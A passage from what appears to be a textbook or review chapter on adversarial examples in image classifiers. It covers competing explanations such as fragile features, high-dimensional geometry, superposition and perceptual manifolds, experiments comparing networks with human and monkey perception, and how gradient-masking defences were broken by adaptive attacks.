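In one of a set of replies published by the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether PGD had also put faint traces of visible features into the altered images. He trained a linear classifier that could use only ten features, all provably robust. Trained on the images with random labels, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly, so visible features may account for a good part of the 63.3%. Trained on the images with next-category labels, it classified only 6.8% correctly, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the 43.7%.

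Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network briefly, took the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labeled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace argues that the first network's mistakes reveal what it has learned. If it calls a horse on grass a frog, the second network can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true.

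Wallace concluded that the 2019 experiment was a case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this restates their own claim, because a second network can learn something useful from the first one's errors only if those errors involve useful features.

A third reply supplied a case where they don't. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network f while ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, keep giving the correct answer. His search minimises

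loss(f, x + δ, target) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x + δ, correct label).

With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, these attacks fooled f 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD attacks transferred 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on his images learned the visible shapes together with their wrong labels and got 2.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on PGD images made under the same limit on changes.

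The labels in Nakkiran's collection also came from a trained network's errors, so distillation can't be the full explanation. His result also supports the link between fragile features and transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network designs on the next-category images and found that the designs that learned more from them were easier to fool with transferred attacks. Nakkiran's images fit the same trend, since networks learn nothing useful from them and they don't transfer.

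Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. His images were entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But after a network had trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. A network that stopped training after one pass through the data was robust.

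Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing training mistakes would not remove those. This claim is weaker than their paper's title suggests, but the experiments support it well.

### Useful for what?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that a pattern can predict labels even if it has little to do with what the image shows. For example, if someone stamps the same meaningless mark on every training image of a cat, a network will learn to use the mark. Li, Wang and colleagues proposed that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels.

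Researchers built CIFAR-10 images containing mainly fragile or mainly robust features, following the method of Ilyas and colleagues. They then trained networks on these images in four ways: with labels, by matching two altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches and by removing noise. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's output and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on ordinary images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust features and 0.31 for the fragile ones. Adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained in different ways.

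This limits the 2019 result without overturning it. Unlike a stamped mark, the fragile features must be present in ordinary test photographs, or the networks could not have classified those photographs. Li and colleagues extracted the features from networks trained with labels, so it isn't very surprising that the features suit that kind of training best. Networks trained without labels may use other fragile features.

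A second, more damaging finding is that the images meant to contain only robust features produced little robustness when networks learned from them without labels. Even with labels, robustness was limited under AutoAttack, the standard set of strong attacks. Success in removing fragile features may therefore depend on the training method and the attack.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on hidden patterns, is that when data vary in very many directions, even a classifier with a tiny error rate makes mistakes close to almost every input.

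Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task in which the correct answer depends on a single quantity. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify the sphere. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones.

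They then searched for errors with PGD, moving each point only along the surface of its sphere so that the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the average distance to an error was 0.18, about a seventh of the distance between the closest two of 10,000 random points (1.25). Errors were this close to typical points even though they were too rare to turn up in 20 million trials.

The reason is that almost all the surface of such a sphere lies near its equator, whichever point is taken as the pole. The height of a random point above or below the equator is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. If a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong, the errors are farthest from other points when they all sit in a cap around one pole. But to cover 1% of the surface, the cap has to reach down to a height of 0.10. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any classifier with accuracy p on an n-dimensional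 sphere, the average distance to an error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 99% and n = 500, that is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For an error rate of one in a million, it is 4.75/22.4, or 0.21. Making the classifier ten thousand times more accurate only doubles the distance.

The researchers trained 60 networks of three different designs, and in all of them the errors were about as far away as the theorem allows. On this task, a network's design made little difference, and it could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

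The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited data it separated the spheres perfectly, so the theorem did not apply to it. With a million training points, most of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range, yet its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. The errors in the coefficients cancelled out on typical points, but an attacker could find points where they didn't.

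*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) solves the task another way, using a feature computed from the distances between data points. A classifier built on this feature is nearly perfect even under attack. Classifying each point by its nearest neighbour fails, because two points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere and one on the inner sphere are only about 1.64 apart.

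### From spheres to photographs

Photographs don't cover a sphere evenly, and Gilmer and colleagues tested how much this matters on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network misclassified 0.7% of the digits, and its errors lay at an average distance of 1.3. The network could therefore have been about five times more robust without making fewer mistakes.

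In the CIFAR-10 networks of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training roughly doubled the error rate on clean images, from 4.7% to 9.2%, but raised robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 from zero to 70.9%. The network with more errors was harder to fool, which is further evidence that the error rate is not what keeps ordinary networks fragile. Paiton and colleagues also found that the distance to the boundary depended much more on the training method than on test accuracy.

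The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry and doubts that they explain practical adversarial examples by themselves. The results do suggest counting the directions in which the data vary rather than the values in a file. Enlarging an image of a digit adds pixels but no new ways for digits to differ, which may be why it didn't make the digits easier to attack in Tanay and Griffin's experiment.

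### More concepts than dimensions

A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, and there is good evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions in the space of those lists. If the directions are at right angles, the network can read one concept without interference from the others. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions. Many networks store more concepts than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, a common image network, scores 1,000 ImageNet categories from a list of 512 numbers, so the directions it uses for those categories can't all be at right angles.

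If concept i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, then reading concept j gives

aⱼ + the sum over all other concepts i of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The sum, called interference, is usually small because most concepts are absent from any one input, but an attacker can add a little of many concepts at once.

A network can store four categories in two dimensions, with A pointing right, B up, C left and D down. A and C are opposites, so the network's score for A is the evidence for A minus the evidence for C. B and D cancel in the same way. The table shows an attack that changes each piece of evidence by 0.06.

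| | Evidence for A | B | C | D | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| After | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The input still contains more evidence for A than for anything else, but the network classifies it as B. Half of the effect comes from C and D, which are irrelevant to the choice between A and B. With four dimensions, the scores after the attack would have been 0.94 and 0.86, and the network would have classified the input correctly.

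*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on tasks where each input holds evidence for k categories and the correct answer is the category with the most evidence. The network has to compress the input into m numbers, fewer than k, before answering. The researchers can recompute the correct answer after any change to the input, so they know whether an attack fooled the network or changed the correct category. In experiments with photographs, researchers have to assume that the attack left the correct category unchanged.

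Their theory predicts that the best way to turn A into B under an L2 budget is to change the evidence for each category i in proportion to vᵢ · (v_B − v_A). In the example, this means lowering the evidence for A and D and raising it for B and C by equal amounts, as in the table. PGD found almost the same attacks without the formula. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual perturbations was 0.97 for 6 categories in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 categories in 30 dimensions, where random directions gave zero.

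When the network had as many dimensions as categories, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial example. Adding categories while keeping the number of dimensions fixed steadily lowered robust accuracy.

How often attacks transferred between networks depended on the training data. When evidence for different categories occurred independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When categories tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When neighbouring categories around a circle occurred together, all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. This is the most direct evidence so far of how training data can give separate networks the same weakness.

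### Superposition in image networks

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They used the final layer's directions to predict how each attack would change the scores of categories other than the correct one and the attacker's target. When the narrow layer had 2 dimensions for the ten categories, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With 10 dimensions, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was only 0.16. Interference in the final layer therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate network.

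A network can also compress its data without a narrow layer. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions one network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but that vulnerability can also arise without it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The arrangement of the features also mattered, since vulnerability dropped when they formed opposite pairs, like A and C above.

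Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a large network. For ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's output from a few concepts in a long list. The reconstructions were more accurate for networks with more adversarial training, as expected if those networks have less superposition. But Gorton and Lewis had no way to run the most important test of their claim, which is to reduce superposition in a real network and see whether the network becomes harder to fool.

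### How much of image space a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at the whole set of images that a network confidently puts in a category. They call it the network's perceptual manifold for that category and define it as

all x with p(category | x) > 0.9,

where each of the D values in x lies between 0 and 1. The manifold for "cat" includes photographs of cats, but also any pattern of noise that the network is at least 90% sure is a cat. To sample it, the researchers start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9.

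They measure the size of the set mainly by its participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Four equal variances give a ratio of 4. Variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance is in one direction.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For an ordinary network with 95% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, the manifold of images it confidently assigned to each category had about 3,060 dimensions. Real photographs of a category had about 10 dimensions by the same measure and about 20 by a measure based on distances between neighbouring samples. On ImageNet, the network's manifolds had more than 130,000 dimensions, and photographs had about 20. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently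 accepts vastly more images as cats than people would.

CLIP gave similar results. Its manifold for a caption of random letters was as large as those for real descriptions, and the samples looked like noise for every caption.

### The distance formula

A set that extends in almost every direction should be close to any image. Salvatore and colleagues made this precise for a simplified manifold, a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with D values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

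(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and each of those directions contributes that much. The second term applies if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image in the other d directions.

With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 (3,052/6) for a 20-dimensional set and 2 (12/6) for a 3,060-dimensional one. The second term is zero for the 20-dimensional set if its radius is at least 1.8, and depends on the radius for the 3,060-dimensional set. In the researchers' simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grew to fill all 3,072 dimensions.

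Even after this large drop, a squared distance of 50 is far more than an attacker needs. Changing every value by 8 brightness levels gives a squared distance of only about 3. The simplified model explains why the distance shrinks but overestimates the size of actual attacks.

### Eighteen networks

The researchers then measured 18 public CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from zero to more than 70%. The manifolds of the more robust networks had fewer dimensions and were farther from random images. The squared distance was about 600 for the smallest manifolds and close to zero for the largest. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

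Even in the most robust networks, the manifolds averaged about 250 dimensions, far more than the 10 for photographs. Samples from them usually looked like noise, except in a few categories whose manifolds had especially few dimensions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the manifold for deer had 80 dimensions, and a sample from it was recognisably a deer.

These results are correlational. Nobody trained these networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds, so adversarial training might reduce the dimension and increase robustness through separate mechanisms. To show that lower dimension itself increases robustness, researchers would have to reduce it directly and then attack the network.

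The sampling method also makes the dimension estimates depend on the distances. Each search starts from random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a small change is enough, the sample is still mostly noise, and a collection of such samples will have nearly as many dimensions as noise. A short distance to the manifold can therefore produce a high participation ratio by itself. Starting from photographs instead gave similar, slightly shorter distances, which supports the distance measurements but doesn't remove this problem from the dimension estimates.

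Paiton and colleagues searched for the decision boundary around real test images instead of using noise. In an adversarially trained network, the change needed to cross the boundary became noticeable at about the twentieth perpendicular direction, much sooner than in an ordinary network. This fits the idea that robust networks are vulnerable in fewer directions, although the search covered only a small part of the space.

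### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different stages. Fragile features are in the data, superposition is in how a network stores what it learns, and a large perceptual manifold may result from either. Gorton and Lewis suggest one connection. If an attack works by adding small amounts of many real features that interfere with the target, a second network trained on the attacked images could learn those features, as in the relabelling experiment.

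Ilyas and colleagues hold that whether a feature is fragile depends on the data and the attacker's budget, but Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares suggests that the network plays a role, since training on the same data gave a robust classifier after one pass and a fragile one after twenty. In the strong form of the geometric explanation, a classifier can become more robust only by making fewer errors. This fits the results on spheres but not those of adversarial training on photographs.

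Only two of the explanations predict transfer. If networks learn the same fragile features, or arrange overlapping concepts in the same way, an attack on one should work on another. The sphere theorem implies that there is an error near every point, but not that two networks make the same errors. The large-manifold explanation doesn't predict transfer either, because an image can be close to the "cat" regions of two networks in different directions. The two explanations that do predict transfer don't account for the length of the output, which seems to limit targeted transfer between speech recognisers.

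The main experiments all used images or artificial data. Salvatore and colleagues propose extending their work to language but haven't done so. Flowers and colleagues found that radio networks with longer input signals lost accuracy sooner under strong attacks, which gives some indirect support to the geometric explanation. None of the explanations accounts for why striped obstacles also fooled hand-written stereo programs, which have no learned features or stored concepts.

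The relabelling experiment would be the easiest to repeat elsewhere, since it needs only labelled data and a gradient attack. A modulation classifier would make a good subject, because decoding the altered signals with a receiver would show whether their true category had changed.

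## Comparison with human perception

People also learn categories from examples, and they sometimes make mistakes. Even rare mistakes can lie close to most inputs, according to the geometric argument from the sphere experiments. People may therefore have adversarial examples too, though not necessarily the same ones as networks.

The usual definition of an adversarial example requires that people still perceive the original category, so by definition no adversarial example can fool a person. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues instead counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people had given the unaltered photograph. They assumed that their changes were too small to alter what the photograph showed.

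### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues could not compute gradients through a human brain, so they optimized each perturbation against ten networks at once and relied on it transferring to people. They also added a layer to the networks that blurs the image away from the centre, as the eye does. The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 brightness levels, which is enough for people to notice.

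The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random noise. They pressed one of two buttons to classify the image as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Some images had no perturbation, some had an adversarial perturbation, and some had the adversarial perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation is just as large, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

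People made more mistakes with the adversarial perturbation than with an upside-down version of it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment of this design. With cats and dogs, only 22 of 35 people did worse.

In another test, neither answer was right. For example, people choosing between cat and dog saw an aeroplane altered towards "dog", with changes of 40 levels. In all three groups of images, participants chose the attacker's answer more than half the time, a bias that noise alone would not cause. The bias was statistically significant only for the quicker responses.

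The perturbation may still cause some of the extra mistakes simply by hiding details people need. When 50 people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they got 13.5% of the adversarial images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

### Unlimited viewing time

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. Each person saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category. The table shows the three designs, using "cat" as an example. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how often people chose the version that the networks scored higher for that category, averaged over all sizes of change.

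| The two versions | People | Chose the predicted version |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like or less cat-like for the networks | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object altered towards "cat", or with the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Another object altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

In the third design, people chose differently between the same two images depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. A preference for the sharper image could explain the results of the first design, but not this one. People therefore respond to some of the same patterns as networks. They responded more strongly to perturbations from networks that compare distant parts of an image than to those from convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods. When the two kinds of perturbation were compared directly, people chose the first kind 60% to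 63% of the time.

The effect is reliable but small. With changes of 2 levels, people chose the predicted version in the third design 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in building the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. Suppose the perturbation decides a share s of the answers and the rest are guesses. The predicted answer then comes up with frequency

s + (1 − s)/2,

so s is 4% for people and about 71% for the network.

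Someone who has to say which of two omelettes looks more like a cat can pick one without believing that either is a cat, so the 4% is not the rate at which people were fooled. People made relatively few errors when classifying single altered images, even with changes of 16 levels.

An earlier dispute concerned the same difference between a reliable effect and a large one. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) asked people to guess which labels networks had given to adversarial images, many of them abstract patterns. In a test with 48 images and 48 possible labels, about 90% of people did better than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) pointed out that chance was one match in 48, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. By this scoring, 45% of people would have counted as agreeing with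 the network even if blindfolded. The average person matched about 10% of the labels, and none of the 335 participants matched half.

People's agreement with the network also depended on the wrong answers offered. Dujmović and colleagues tested ten images, including an orange curve that the network classified as a volcano. When the alternatives shared visible features with the image, such as a lighter and a table lamp for the orange curve, agreement was 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. With randomly chosen alternatives, it was 49.8%.

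### Attacking neurons in a monkey

A weak effect on people's answers doesn't show that the brain's individual neurons are robust. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. If r(x) is a site's response to image x, they measured its sensitivity as

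the average over images of max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, where ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

divided by how much the response normally varies between photographs. This allowed them to compare neurons with units in a network.

To find the perturbations, the researchers fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings, attacked it with PGD and showed the monkey the resulting images. They then refitted the network to the new responses and repeated the process over six days.

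Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive. The comparison understates the neurons' sensitivity, because the researchers attacked the networks directly but could attack the neurons only through an imperfect model. As the model improved, the measured effect of a perturbation of L2 size 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second and last days. In a separate test, people detected changes of this size 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

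Images from a site's least preferred category, altered within an L2 budget of 10 (about 7 brightness levels if spread evenly across the image), produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for unaltered images from its most preferred category.

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why sensitive neurons don't seem to make perception fragile. Recognition may be less robust than people assume, or the brain may correct errors, either by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage. The monkey only had to look at the images, not identify them, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

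### Images that change what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested the first explanation in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* by using adversarially trained networks to design images for people. They recruited 119 people online, showed each image for 200 milliseconds and gave them nine animal categories to choose from.

When an adversarially trained network was used to perturb photographs with an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had little effect. Perturbations still had to be about twice as large to cause the same error rate in people as in a second adversarially trained network.

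This effect is far more than a slight bias, but the budget is large. Spread evenly, it allows changes of about 20 brightness levels. Concentrated in one place, it can change every value in a 34 × 34 patch by half the full range, enough to paint in a small animal. Guo, Lee, DiCarlo and colleagues had cited earlier work showing that an attacker with an L2 budget above 20 can change people's answers just by pasting in an object. They calculated that Elsayed's 32 levels correspond to an L2 budget of 48.7.

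Gaziv and colleagues tested blending in a photograph of the target animal, which had no effect within the same limit on the size of the change. The network-generated changes were therefore much more efficient than blending. However, blending spreads the change over the whole image, which makes it a weaker alternative than pasting in a small object.

### Whether robust networks share human categories

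If perturbations from robust networks affect people and those from ordinary networks hardly do, robust networks may process images more like people do. Experiments on neurons give this some support. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an ordinary and a robust version of one network. The two versions predicted a monkey's neural responses to photographs almost equally well, but images designed with the robust version controlled the neurons much more precisely.

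In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used subtle image changes to push neural activity at about ten recording sites in a chosen direction. Across three monkeys, the intended shift was typically about 2.5 times the unintended one, but the measured effects were smaller and less precise than the network predicted.

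Other comparisons suggest the opposite. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measured how closely the evidence behind networks' category decisions matched that in macaque visual cortex. Nine adversarially trained networks had an average correlation of 0.27 with the monkeys, slightly lower than that of ordinary networks. Those trained by similar procedures had a correlation of 0.69 with each other. Adversarial training seems to have moved the networks towards a common solution that differs from the monkeys'.

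The most direct test of categories came in 2026. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used images on which two robust networks, f₁ and f₂, confidently disagree. For two categories A and B, the researchers searched for an image x that minimises

−ln f₁(A | x) − ln f₂(B | x),

where each f is the probability the network gives to that category. They searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator, so that the results would contain object-like shapes instead of noise. Four networks and eight categories, including lion, race car and container ship, gave 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between A and B with no time limit, and ten of them judged each image. The table shows how well different predictors matched an individual's choices.

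| Predictor | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Network used to make the image | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four networks, on images made with the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| Seventeen other robust networks | 60.7–73.2% |
| Another person | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people | 85.9% |

The four figures in the first row have to average 50%, because the two networks behind each image always disagree and every match for one is a miss for the other. The row therefore reflects less badly on the networks than it seems to, though it does show that none of the four was closer to people than its rivals. In a simulation, a network with the same preferences as the average person scored about 86%.

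The seventeen other networks are better evidence, since nobody designed the images to fool them. On average, they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than another person did. The more robust networks did not agree with people any more often than the rest.

The study tested only robust networks, so it can't show whether ordinary ones would do worse. It cites a 2020 experiment by Golan and colleagues in which ordinary networks did do worse. When a robust and an ordinary network disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust one. Adversarial training can therefore bring a network's judgments closer to people's and still leave a large gap. It teaches a network only to keep its answer the same within a small distance of each training photograph, and the BigGAN images could be farther than that from any photograph.

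Networks can also be insensitive to changes that people notice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, adjusted noise until a chosen layer of a network responded to it as it did to a real photograph or recording. When they matched a late layer, the network still recognised the object or word, but people's accuracy was close to chance. This was true of all ten image networks and both speech networks in the main experiments. Changes to training or design made the generated images and sounds easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as natural ones.

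*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reversed the usual attack by requiring a change larger than ε that leaves the network's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, the network's confidence in its answer stayed high while a second network's accuracy fell to 49%. A pilot with five people also found a gap, but the sample was too small to measure it. Both results fit the evidence that a network's categories extend in far more directions than photographs do.

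### Why a fair comparison is difficult

Every attack on people so far has been a transfer attack, because nobody can compute a gradient through a brain. Experiments can therefore overestimate human robustness but not easily underestimate it, as is also true of measured robust accuracy. It is fairer to compare people with networks that the attacker also can't access, such as those that Veerabadran's and Gaziv's groups included.

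People also take in an image differently from an ordinary network, which receives the whole image at once, equally sharp everywhere. The eye sees sharply only near the centre of gaze and moves several times a second. A longer look gives the brain time to send signals back from later stages to earlier ones. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that this feedback may protect people who have enough time. But they also consider it possible that such people are just as vulnerable, and that attacks built on networks without feedback fail to transfer to them. Gaziv's group found that large perturbations had almost the same effect at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so a longer look doesn't protect people from every perturbation.

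The hardest problem is deciding what counts as an error. If a photograph of a dog is altered until everyone reports a bird, then the answer "bird", from a person or a network, is wrong by the original label but right by human judgement. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by judging the answers of people who had little time against those of people who had unlimited time. They acknowledge that an attempt to fool people with unlimited time would need a better standard than human labels.

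## Defences that failed and how testing changed

A weak attack makes both people and networks look more robust than they are. A defence can itself weaken an attack by making the gradient less useful to the attacker, without removing any adversarial examples.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case in which an undefended network's scores are rounded to very fine steps. The network's answers hardly change, so the old adversarial examples still work. But the score now has a slope of zero on every step, so PGD has no direction to follow, and someone who tested the network only with PGD would find it almost unbreakable. An attacker could still estimate the slope by comparing the scores of inputs far enough apart to span several steps.

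Researchers call this effect gradient masking. It also explains why the small neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 at first seemed hard to fool.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for gradient masking in nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand white-box attacks, without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masking, which had three causes. Some contained a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Some made random choices, so the gradient changed from one run to the next. Others passed the image through a network many times, which can shrink the gradient to nothing or make it extremely large.

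### Recovering the gradient

Suppose a defence applies a cleaning step g, such as JPEG compression, before the classifier f, so that the output is f(g(x)). The step has no useful gradient, but g(x) must stay close to x or the classifier would fail on ordinary images. The attacker can therefore run the image through g as usual and then, when computing slopes, pretend that g changed nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

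Each step of the search is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out. Carlini and Wagner had already got past MP3 compression this way. Athalye and colleagues extended the idea to any step that a smooth function can approximate, and called the method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real step and uses the approximation only to calculate the slopes. Replacing the real step with the approximation throughout worked much less well or not at all.

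Thermometer encoding shows why an attacker sometimes needs a smooth imitation of a defence. The defence turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The abrupt switches from 0 to 1 give an attacker no useful slopes, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing each switch with a ramp when computing slopes. The defence's original paper had reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. BPDA reduced that to zero, and to 1% with changes of up to 4 levels.

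An attacker can use expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, against defences that make random choices. At every step, the attacker averages the gradient over several of the defence's own random transformations. One defence randomly resized each image and added a random border. Its inventors had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging over a random sample of them was enough to defeat the defence. Every attack produced the attacker's chosen label, even when success required it to work in all ten trials.

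### What remained of the nine

The table shows the four defences with directly comparable figures, each at a budget that its inventors had chosen.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Dropping pixels or rebuilding the image from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more probable one | 46% | 9% |

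Two more defences fell to 0% and 5% accuracy. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either. On CIFAR-10, one kept 47% accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8 levels, and the other kept 15% against changes of up to about 4.

The original results for thermometer encoding already showed a problem. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from a different network. An attacker with full access can also use transferred examples, so the white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much. BPDA lowered it to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network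 had trained on adversarial examples from a weak attack and learned to resist only those.

Athalye and colleagues listed this and four other signs of masking:

- A single gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
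- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Many researchers then treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a network that adds random noise internally can pass all five checks and still get most of its apparent robustness from gradient masking.

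### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. In 2017 almost no paper proposing a defence tested it against one, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr and colleagues therefore examined thirteen recent defences to see whether the reported results had become trustworthy. They defeated all thirteen with stronger attacks that used only well-known techniques.

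The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The budget was 8 brightness levels, except for the diverse group of networks, where it was about 2.5.

| Defence | Earlier figure | Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several networks joined by an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ from each other | 48.4% | 0% |
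| Mixing the input with random images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| One adversarially trained detector per category | 55% | 37% |

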